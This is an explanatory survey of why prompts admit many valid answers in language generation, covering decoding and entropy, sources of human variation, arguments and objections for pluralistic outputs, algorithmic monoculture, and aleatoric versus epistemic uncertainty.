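# Representing many legitimate answers and writing styles in text generation, and evaluating pluralistic output

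## Why one prompt has many acceptable texts

Natural language generation is the field of computing that studies programs that translate, summarise, answer questions, tell stories and do other kinds of writing. Nearly all such programs are now large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge collections of text how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. The text a user gives the program is the *prompt*. Some prompts have one right answer, but most do not. If ten people were asked to translate a paragraph, comfort a friend or say whether a household should own a gun, they would write ten different texts, and several would be good. *Production variability* is the amount of difference between the texts people write in response to the same prompt.

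Some researchers think a language model that serves people with many views and writing styles should be able to produce a similar range of texts, instead of only the one it assigns the highest probability. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason to study the uncertainty in a model's probabilities.

### A generator is a probability distribution over texts

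A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

To turn these numbers into a text, a second procedure, *decoding*, picks one token after another. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) treat the model and the decoding procedure together as the text generator, because how often each text appears depends on both. By this definition, one model used with two different decoding procedures counts as two generators.

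Greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, takes the most probable token at every step, so it returns the same text each time. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can differ at any word. A setting called *temperature* (T) sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature near 0 amounts to greedy decoding, T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a very high T makes every token equally likely, including those that make no sense. Many systems therefore also exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k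 most likely tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses that temperature adds nothing to what the model has learned. It only changes how often less likely tokens are drawn.

The *mode* is the single most probable output. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at each step, can produce a different text. Suppose a generator begins its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three endings, so that each "Yes" text has probability 0.2. The other 40% of the time it begins with "No" and adds the same ending in nine cases out of ten, which gives that text a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding produces a "Yes" text, but the mode is a "No" text. A reader shown only the mode would therefore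 see "No", even though the generator answers "Yes" more often.

The single most likely text becomes less typical as texts get longer. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost never occur. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes the same problem in text, where the mode (the most likely output) of a distribution with very many dimensions is systematically untypical of what the distribution produces. Baan and colleagues also object that searching for the mode ignores how the rest of the probability is distributed. Two generators can share a mode even though one puts nearly all its probability there and the other spreads it widely.

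*Entropy* puts a number on the difference. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, since it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one came up. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give only about 0.24 bits. Shares of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 have the same mode as that lopsided case but an entropy of almost exactly 2.

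The formula is hard to apply to real text for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many possible texts, so nobody can add up all the terms. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore sample a few texts for each prompt and compare them in pairs. Second, the result depends on what counts as a different answer. Ten equally likely rewordings of one opinion have an entropy of 3.3 bits if each string counts separately and 0 bits if only the opinion counts.

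### Comparing one text with another

Developers have long checked generated text against a *reference text*, a person's answer to the same prompt. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases the two share. This is reasonable when most good answers resemble each other. But Giulianelli and colleagues point out that for a story or a conversation, one reference or even a handful cannot represent everything a writer might reasonably have meant to say, and a good answer that differs from the reference scores badly.

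To compare meaning instead of words, researchers use *sentence embeddings*. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, which is 0.2 here.

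Giulianelli and colleagues use cosine distance as one of three measures of how much two texts differ. For the other two, they count the word sequences and the part-of-speech sequences (noun, verb and so on) that the texts do not share. The part-of-speech count picks up differences in grammar. Their example of two replies to "How is your day?", "Fantastic, thank you!" and "I asked you first", are far apart in both words and meaning. The average distance over many pairs of a generator's answers to one prompt measures its *output diversity*. Embeddings capture many features of a text, though, so two essays on gun ownership can have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even if they reach opposite conclusions.

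### How training shapes the probabilities

Several rounds of training produce the probabilities behind the text a user sees. A *base model* has only learned to predict the next token of existing text, so it continues a prompt without really answering it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and ends with facts about the calendar year 2009.

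*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the base model further on pairs of prompts and good responses, so that it learns to follow instructions. *Preference optimisation* then makes the answers people prefer more likely. One method trains a *reward model* on human preferences to score answers, then uses those scores in *reinforcement learning*, where the generator produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Another method, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, describes it as fine-tuning on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Where a simple rule can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, reinforcement learning can use that rule instead of a reward model. An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare answers, often because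 human raters are slow and expensive.

Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about language style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and people differ on both.

### The double triangle of language production

People differ for several reasons, which Baan and colleagues separate in a diagram called the "double triangle of language production". It builds on C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards's 1923 triangle of reference, which connects a word, the thought it evokes and the thing it stands for. Other researchers had already used the older triangle to explain why people who label data disagree. Writing a text involves more than picking a label, so Baan and colleagues add a second triangle. The left triangle covers how a writer interprets the prompt, and the right one covers how the writer produces an answer. The process from prompt to finished text has three steps, and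 each step can lead from one starting point to many results.

**From the prompt to an inferred meaning.** The writer has to decide what the prompt means. Baan and colleagues name three reasons why writers may decide differently:

- Ambiguity. A "date" may be a fruit, an appointment or a day. "The fish is ready to eat" may describe a meal or a hungry fish. The Greek sentence "Τρώει" leaves out its subject, so an English translator has to choose between "he eats", "she eats" and "it eats".
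- Complexity. Rare words, or an image crowded with objects, are harder to process, and people make different things of them.
- Error. A misspelling in the prompt can send readers off in different directions.

We can't directly observe how a person interprets an item they are labeling or a prompt they are answering. A labeler picks from a fixed list, which at least limits what the item can mean, but a writer's interpretation shows only indirectly in the answer.

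**From the inferred meaning to an intended meaning.** Two writers who understand a prompt identically can still want to say different things. How far they can diverge depends on how open-ended the task is. A translator has to convey what the source text means, while someone continuing a story can take it almost anywhere. Within those limits, what writers choose to say depends on their perspective, including their background, social position and opinions.

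Writers can express the same meaning in many ways, for example by choosing a different synonym or using the active voice instead of the passive. Baan and colleagues attribute this variation to the mental process of putting thoughts into words, which does not run the same way every time, and to cognitive and social differences that make some words and constructions come more easily to one speaker than to another. The effort of writing also causes slips, which add to the variety.

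Giulianelli and colleagues list only two sources, the goals a writer may have and the ways of putting a goal into words. These match the second and third steps. The double triangle also includes the reading of the prompt, and the gun question shows why that matters.

### "Should we have guns at home?"

Baan and colleagues use this question to illustrate how geography and social background produce different intents. It also illustrates the other steps. "We" might mean one family or the citizens of a country. "Should" might refer to what is prudent, what is right or what the law ought to allow. The four answers below are invented.

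| Answer | How the writer reads the question | What the writer wants to convey |
|---|---|---|
| "No. I'd worry about the kids every single day." | Advice for one household | A gun would make this home more dangerous |
| "With children in the house, I would advise against it." | Advice for one household | A gun would make this home more dangerous |
| "Yes, in a locked safe. The police are forty minutes away." | Advice for one household | A gun would make this home safer |
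| "Yes. That's no business of the government's." | Whether the law should allow it | A ban would be wrong |

The two answers that mention children differ in style. One is blunt and personal and the other is measured, but a reader who wanted to know only what the writers think could treat them as the same. The answer about the police differs from both in viewpoint. The answer about the government contradicts none of the other three because it addresses a different question. A person can advise a family against buying a gun and also oppose a law that forbids it, but counting yeses and noes would wrongly put that person on both sides of one dispute.

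Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Continues to Favor Stricter Gun Laws* reports an October 2023 poll in which 64% of US adults thought having guns made homes safer and 32% thought it made them more dangerous. In the same poll, 56% wanted stricter gun laws and 27% wanted to ban handguns for ordinary citizens. Since 64% and 56% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of adults, on these estimates, must think that guns make homes safer and also want stricter laws. Someone with both opinions will sound like a supporter or a critic of guns depending on which question they think the prompt is asking.

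Even people who read the prompt the same way disagree, and how much they disagree depends on who is asked. Among people with a gun in the household, Gallup found that 86% said "safer" and 12% said "more dangerous". Among people without one, 45% said "safer" and 49% said "more dangerous", so the most common answer differs between the groups. If everyone who gave neither answer counts as a third group, the entropy is about 0.7 bits for the gun households, 1.3 bits for the others and 1.1 bits for the whole sample. The shares also change over time. In 2000, a majority of 51% said "more dangerous". So "the range of human answers" to this prompt means little without a specified *reference population*, the people whose answers the generator should represent, and probably a year too.

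Viewpoint and style are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Calling the same object "protection" or "a weapon" is a choice of words, yet most readers would take it as a hint about the writer's opinion. In the double triangle, a difference belongs to the last step only if the two wordings are paraphrases, and people will not always agree on whether they are. The double triangle is best used as a list of steps where two writers might have diverged, because the finished text alone does not show which step it was.

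### One writer and many writers

A person who is asked the same thing twice will also usually change the wording, and sometimes the opinion. Giulianelli and colleagues note that both of their sources of variability operate within an individual as well as across a population. For example, an expert who simplifies the same sentence several times may paraphrase it the first time, reorder it the second and split it in two the third.

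The same collection of answers can come from people who disagree with each other or from people who each vary their own answers. Suppose half the people in one town always answer "yes" to a question and half always answer "no", while everyone in another town answers by tossing a coin. Collecting one answer from each resident gives about a 50:50 split in both towns, which is an entropy of about 1 bit. But each resident's own answers have an entropy of 0 bits in the first town and 1 bit in the second, so distinguishing the towns requires repeated answers from the same people.

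For something measurable, such as the length of a sentence, the total variation splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a writer + variance between the writers' averages

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of variance that comes from differences between writers. It is close to 1 when writers differ from each other but each is consistent, and close to 0 when you can infer little about a text from who wrote it.

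In *Examining the stability of dementia‐relevant speech measures*, Robin, van den Berg and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt fixed by having 50 cognitively healthy Dutch speakers, aged 68 on average, describe the same picture aloud on five days. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation that comes from differences between speakers, ranged from 0.22 to 0.92 depending on the speech feature. Seven of ten features had an ICC above 0.5, both with the repeated picture and with a new one each day. Some features of speech are thus stable within a person, while others vary from day to day. The participants also said more over the five days, perhaps from practice, so part of the within-person variation is an effect of repeating the test.

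*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) reports more variation within each person's writing than between people. The study scored three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum, on 26 psychological scales such as extraversion and attitude to risk. Differences between people accounted for only 26 to 28% of the variation in scores. The remaining 72 to 74% includes measurement error and the effect of the subject, since the posts answered different prompts. Harry and colleagues argue that error cannot explain the result because two scoring methods gave similar shares. That is weak evidence, because the two methods hardly agreed on individual scales, with an average correlation of 0.06 between their scores for the same trait. The study supports the general point that people do not write to a fixed profile, but its percentages probably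 overstate how much one person's writing varies when the prompt stays the same.

The same split applies to generators that receive a *persona*, a description of the person they should write as. Variety across their answers may come from the personas or from the randomness of sampling. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) separates the two by drawing three texts for each persona. The average ICC over seven writing features ranged from 0.166 for the model MiniMax-M2-Her to 0.505 for Qwen3-4B. Most of the variety in MiniMax-M2-Her's writing therefore came from sampling rather than from the personas.

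In one study, persona attributes accounted for more variation in language models' survey answers than in real people's. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The persona attributes explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. In the models' answers, they accounted for variation equal to 62% of the total human variation for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Real people with the same attributes still disagree a great deal, but rerunning a model on the same persona reproduced only 12% of the human variation that the attributes leave unexplained. The study covers survey responses rather than prose, but its results give a reason to doubt that more samples from one persona can replace asking more people.

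### What writers are told changes what they write

Human variety is also hard to observe because researchers collect reference texts by giving people instructions, and those instructions influence what people write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for which paid workers had written questions or similar items after seeing a few examples in the instructions. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant pattern, such as "How long did…", and about 60% of what the workers wrote followed the same pattern.

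That could just mean that the pattern suits the task, so Parmar and colleagues also ran a small test with ten graduate students in the field. When the instructions for writing questions about the duration of events included examples, 68% of the questions used the "how long" pattern, compared with 38% without examples. On a task about working out who or what a passage refers to, the dominant pattern fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. Ten people is a small sample, and quiz questions are a narrow kind of writing, but both drops are large.

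Instructions can also increase the variation among texts. Giulianelli and colleagues used a set of sentence simplifications whose writers were told to vary their methods, which probably explains why the grammar of these texts differs so much. In their dialogue data, individual workers wrote up to three replies to the same conversation and could make sure the replies differed. They were also told to avoid short, generic answers like "Sure", which are common in real conversation. The stories in another collection came from a Reddit forum where writers can read each other's work before posting, and one prompt there asked for all the stories to be set in the same world.

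Asking one person for several answers may exaggerate the variety. Asking several people separately may understate it if they all write the first thing that comes to mind, or increase it if they read the prompt differently. Most datasets record only one reference text for each prompt. Baan and colleagues call the missing variety a form of data sparsity, since other answers exist but nobody collected them.

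## The argument for representing many answers, and the objections to it

The case for a generator that represents many answers, and not only its mode, rests on four premises:

1. Many prompts have several legitimate answers.
2. The mode does not show what the other answers are or how probable they are.
3. Some good decisions, such as asking users what they mean or showing them several views, depend on that information.
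4. One generator serves a great many people, so a habit that does no harm in one conversation can do harm across all of them.

Baan and colleagues argue for every point in this list except the one about collective harm, which comes from research on what happens when many people rely on the same algorithm. The premises don't imply that every answer deserves a place or that answers should vary at random. Several common objections are to those stronger claims.

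### Many prompts have several good answers

The question about guns at home has several good answers because people read it differently and hold different views. Even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, one theorem can have many valid proofs. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often kept to a single proof strategy, such as Euclid's, and that many valid answers never came from any of the models.

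Many prompts have only one right answer, and users don't want a range of replies to them. Dhingra's *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) gives the example "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?" In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) accept this objection and build on it. They divide prompts into eight kinds and state, for each kind, what would make two answers differ in a way that matters to a user.

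| Kind of task | Example | What good answers may differ in |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing that matters |
| Several correct answers | Any one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer they give |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The number |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
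| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view taken |

To check these categories against ordinary judgement, Jain and colleagues showed 105 pairs of answers to 22 people. Half judged whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half applied the definition for that kind of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions seem to match what people already think, although the study was small and left out mathematics. Among those who judged without the definitions, agreement was 99% on questions with one correct answer and 74% on creative writing, so people are apparently less sure what makes two stories different.

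Dhingra sorts prompts by their purpose instead. Answers should agree when the purpose is factual accuracy or safety, and should usually vary when it is usefulness to the user or fair representation of social groups. Each category has exceptions. Two programs may look different as long as they do the same thing, and a person in a long conversation expects consistency even if other users should get different answers.

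### The most probable text leaves out the alternatives

Very different generators can share a mode. How much this matters depends on how good and how probable that mode is. Machine translation researchers collected evidence on both around 2020.

Translation systems at the time normally looked for the mode with *beam search*, which can miss it because it extends only a handful of promising partial translations at each step and drops the rest. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search that always finds the mode. Each new token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so extending a text always makes it less probable. The search could therefore abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

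They ran the exact search on 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the model's most probable German translation contained no words. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Even their strongest model gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. Beam search had produced decent translations only because it so often failed to find the most probable one.

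For example, if each of the 20 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more likely, even though the system would produce an empty translation only once in a thousand draws.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found much the same in real systems. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. Depending on the language and the kind of text, an empty translation appeared for between 3% and 33% of sentences, and for those sentences only about once per 1,000 draws. No other translation dominated either. For Nepali and Sinhala texts unlike the training data, all 1,000 draws covered less than 1% of the total probability on average. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the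 most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. The sampled translations also resembled human ones in length and word choice more closely than beam search output did.

Low probability alone isn't a good reason to reject a text, though. If thousands of good translations share the probability, each of them is improbable, including the best one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is inadequate, but for different reasons. It investigates what causes bad modes and whether methods that seek the mode can still be useful. Eikema and Aziz's own results are some evidence that they can. On METEOR, another score of overlap with a human translation, beam search averaged 28.6 on their test texts and a single random draw averaged 22.4.

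These systems are old, and we can't infer much from their empty translations about current assistants, which have had further training and usually sample their answers. The point about distributions with the same mode doesn't depend on those translations.

A more practical objection is that a user normally reads only one answer, so the others hardly matter. Eikema and Aziz's reply is that the others can help to choose it. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, the system draws S texts y₁, …, y_S and returns the candidate h with the highest average utility:

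(u(y₁, h) + … + u(y_S, h)) / S

Here u(y, h) measures how well h would serve if y were the right answer. In the earlier example, the generator answers "Yes" 60% of the time, but its mode is a "No" text. If u is 1 when two texts agree on yes or no and 0 when they don't, every "Yes" text scores about 0.6 and every "No" text about 0.4, so the method returns a "Yes". Searching for the mode amounts to using a utility that is 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise.

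With only 30 draws per sentence, this method averaged 28.8 METEOR on the test texts, about level with beam search. It did better for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and worse for German (34.4 against 37.1). So a system can gain from using the alternatives even if it shows only one text, but these scores don't show whether people should see more than one answer. In the example, every user would be told "Yes", even though "No" has 40% of the probability.

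### Some decisions need the alternatives

Baan and colleagues write that a system with a good representation of the alternatives could ask a clarifying question, decline to answer, pass the decision to someone else, or adapt to a particular user.

Dhingra's example of an ambiguous question is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" The answer is Joe Biden until January 20 and Donald Trump after that. Suppose that answering the wrong reading of a question carries a penalty of 1 and asking a clarifying question carries a penalty of 0.2. A generator that assigns 95% probability to one reading should answer, since the expected penalty is 0.05. If the split is 55% to 45%, the expected penalty for answering is 0.45, so it should ask. The most probable reading is the same in both cases, so the generator can't decide whether to ask from that reading alone. Here a short reply could give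 both names with the dates, but that isn't practical when each reading needs a page of legal advice. The calculation also assumes that the probabilities reflect what users may have meant and not the generator's ignorance.

Medical diagnosis can also call for several answers, because the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) compares a model trained to give one diagnosis per response with a model trained to give three. The comparison used 30 answers from each model for each of 5,000 test cases. The model trained to give three produced about eight distinct diagnoses per case, nearly twice as many as the other. It also covered more of the correct diagnoses, so at least some of the extra ones were right.

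People who build systems need to see the alternatives too. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), practitioners complained that a single output gives a misleading picture of a model. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand.

Varied answers can also include errors or dangerous advice. Jain and colleagues found that higher temperatures and general instructions to be diverse produced, on average, two different answers to questions with one correct answer, so at least one of the two must have been wrong. Their method has the model classify the prompt first, then asks only for the kind of variety that suits the prompt. With this method, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet kept to one answer on questions with one correct answer, and on mathematics problems the method produced two or three different solution strategies.

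This works only if the classification is right, which it was about 85% of the time for the commercial models and about 50% for the open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The effect on quality depends on how quality and variety are measured. When a general reward model scored quality and the researchers measured variety by vocabulary, more variety went with clearly lower quality. When LLM judges scored both, using criteria written for each task, the loss was small, though more noticeable for the open-weight models. This second result suggests that quality and variety conflict less than people thought, but it relies on language models to judge both.

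A single prompt can also need both agreement and variety. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Facts about drug interactions and warnings about dangerous doses should be the same in every answer, but each answer should also cover a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. If that range appeared only across many samples, one patient would read about therapy and the next only about pills, by chance.

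Dhingra also warns that training changes all of a model's behaviour at once, so work on safety can narrow its creative writing or reduce the cultural variety in its answers. The framework identifies such conflicts but includes no way to resolve them.

### Which answers deserve a place

Listing several views can make a settled question look open, which journalists call false balance. Jain and colleagues also warn that a model that tries to avoid sameness when it answers an encyclopedia question could misrepresent historical events. The argument for representing many answers covers only legitimate ones, which excludes debunked claims, but somebody then has to decide which answers are legitimate.

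A view's popularity does not establish that it is correct, and a view that hardly anyone holds can still be correct or morally important. In the Gallup poll, 64% of US adults said that guns make homes safer. That is good evidence about opinion, but whether those adults are right depends partly on facts about injuries and burglaries that no opinion poll can establish.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, discuss three ways a model can represent a range of views: it can set out every reasonable view, take a perspective on request, or give each opinion as often as a population holds it. They point out that developers who use these methods still decide which perspectives are "in bounds" or follow the distribution of public opinion, and that either choice may silence marginalised views. Adapting to each user can instead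 create personal echo chambers. Ziems and colleagues add that some communities, especially Indigenous groups, do not want developers to collect their opinions at all.

This seems the most serious difficulty for the argument. Frequency is the right guide when a user asks what people think. When a user asks what is true or what to do, a developer has to rely on evidence and judge which disagreements are reasonable, and people disagree about that too.

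### One generator answers very many people

If a model tells a knock-knock joke whenever someone asks for a joke, a person who asks once may be happy with it. The sameness shows only when that person asks again or when many users compare their jokes. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites studies that found AI help can also make people's own writing more alike.

The theory behind this premise comes from research on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term recalls farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

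In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either human. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

A more accurate tool can produce a worse result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally poor. The algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. Each human evaluator ranks that candidate first two thirds of the time, second one sixth and third one sixth.

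- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. They miss the excellent one only when the algorithm ranks that person last, so one of them succeeds 90% of the time.
- If both use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first misses the excellent candidate a third of the time. The other firm's independent ranking then finds that person in three cases out of four. Both miss in only one case out of twelve, so one of them succeeds about 91.7% of the time.

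Each firm still has a reason to adopt the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 45% chance of getting the excellent candidate if it does the same, and about 41% if it doesn't. If its rival uses a human, the firm's chance is about 54% with the algorithm and 46% without it. So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

The loss in this example is tiny, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) examines how large it can get. For a more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the paper proves that the best achievable total value is at most twice what the firms get when each follows its own interest. It calls this reassuring, though firms could still lose up to half the achievable value, which is a lot. The guarantee also requires that, for any two candidates, the advice is more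 likely to rank them correctly than wrongly. If the advice can violate that condition without limit, the loss has no bound.

Those results concern employers, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at applicants. It measures *outcome homogenization* by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, one applicant in eight gets no interview anywhere. If all three use the same system with the same criteria, half get none, so the measure is 4.

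In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although their error rates were almost identical. Building on a shared foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. For images, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They also note that such overlap isn't always unjust, since someone must go without a job when there are more applicants than jobs.

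In the hiring model, sameness does harm because two firms can't hire the same person. This doesn't carry over to all text, since a joke told to one user can still be told to the next. The model fits better where people compete with what they write, such as business ideas or contest entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studies Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive models. The choices developers left to an AI model converged on common defaults, while those they made themselves stayed diverse. In contests with more similar entries, scores also fell further between the public ranking and the final one, which uses hidden data. That is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if many entrants made the same mistake.

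Competition does not necessarily make language models choose differently from one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded different ones, while people varied their choices. In the 2026 paper's own freight market, the models' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether they stayed concentrated depended on the market's institutions.

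Human variety is a useful comparison for a generator's output, but it isn't necessarily the right target, because some of it comes from slips of the pen, misread prompts and prejudice. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Because employers differ, an applicant turned away by one of those firms may get an interview elsewhere, but that doesn't justify building the bias into a machine. Training data is another possible standard. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses the term *generative monoculture* for output that is much less diverse than the data a model learned from, but that data contains the same errors and prejudices. The right amount of variety is sometimes lower than the human amount, as in dosage advice, and sometimes higher, as when someone wants more ideas than a group of colleagues would produce.

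### Five prompts

The question "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one correct answer, nine, but more than one method of reaching it. A teacher might list the divisors, or write 196 as 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1), and a student who is stuck on one method may want to see the other. If a generator answers "nine" in 60 draws out of 100 and gives other numbers in the rest, the system can use those other numbers as a warning, but it should not show them to the student as alternatives.

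In translation, the source text determines what to say, so most of the legitimate variety is in wording. The Greek sentence "Τρώει" is an exception because it leaves out the subject and can mean "he eats" or "she eats". A system that always writes "he eats" gives a possible translation each time, but over millions of sentences it removes women from the text. Earlier sentences may show which is right, and if they don't, the system can ask or show both versions.

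**"Did astronauts land on the Moon in 1969?" is a settled empirical question.** They did, and every answer should say so. If a tenth of some population doubted it, a generator that matched that population's opinions would deny the landing in one answer out of ten. The doubters' view belongs in an answer to a different question, about what people believe and why. Answers can still vary in length, tone and the evidence they explain.

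All four premises apply to a moral dispute such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Thoughtful people disagree, and a model that habitually gave one answer would push everyone who asks towards the same view. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that where people's values differ, a model with homogeneous answers is inevitably biased towards one part of the range. However, the argument does not determine which kind of answer the user should get. A survey of positions is fair but may not help someone who has to decide what to cook. An answer fitted to the user's own values is more useful but may never challenge them, and an answer drawn at random from the range gives each person only one side.

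The objections are weakest for a prompt such as "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper," because a story can't be false in the way a medical claim can, and a strange one does little harm. By the standard of Jain and colleagues, a new story needs a different plot, setting or point of view, so changing the keeper's name isn't enough. Someone who wants one bedtime story may not care whether other families hear the same one, but a novelist who asks for ten openings will notice if they are all alike, and so will a magazine editor who receives similar openings from ten different people.

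## Telling several good answers apart from not knowing

A generator can spread its probability over many answers because many are good, or because it hasn't learned which one is right. It can suggest any of several good gift ideas, but if it hasn't learned when a canal opened, it should look up the date or say that it doesn't know.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation in what the model is trying to predict, so it remains however good the model is. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and better training can reduce it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the division with two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin, so any spread in the model's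 answers reflects epistemic uncertainty. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several plausible answers, so even a perfect model would spread its probability over them.

They define both kinds mathematically. If p\* stands for the true shares of the answers and p for the model's probabilities, then, summing over all answers,

−Σ p\* log₂ p = −Σ p\* log₂ p\* + Σ p\* log₂ (p\* / p)

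The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the entropy of the true shares, is the aleatoric part. The second is the epistemic part, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true shares.

Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" If each has a true probability of one third and the model gives each one third, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is 1.58 bits and the epistemic part is 0. If the model gives one third to each of three answers when only one is right, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1.58 bits. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to distinguish the two. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of answers.

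### Where uncertainty comes from and whether it can shrink

Baan and colleagues object that the usual division mixes up where uncertainty comes from (the data or the model) with whether anyone can reduce it. They argue that reducibility depends mostly on what the developer does, although people often assume that uncertainty from the data is irreducible and uncertainty from the model is reducible. They propose a taxonomy with one dimension for source and another for reducibility. The table gives examples of the four combinations, based on their discussion.

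| Source | Reducible | Not reducible |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Summaries differ because the instructions left the length open. Clearer instructions would make them more alike. | Writers who mean the same thing choose different synonyms, and the developer knows nothing about them that would predict the choice. |
| Model | The developer keeps several plausible settings of the model's parameters and collects more data where they disagree. | The developer keeps only one setting, so the system has no record of what other settings would have predicted. |

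The corners are the ends of a scale, and problems in the data can't always be separated from problems in the model. For example, a misspelled prompt is a problem in the data, but how much harm it does depends on whether the model processes text as letters or as whole words.

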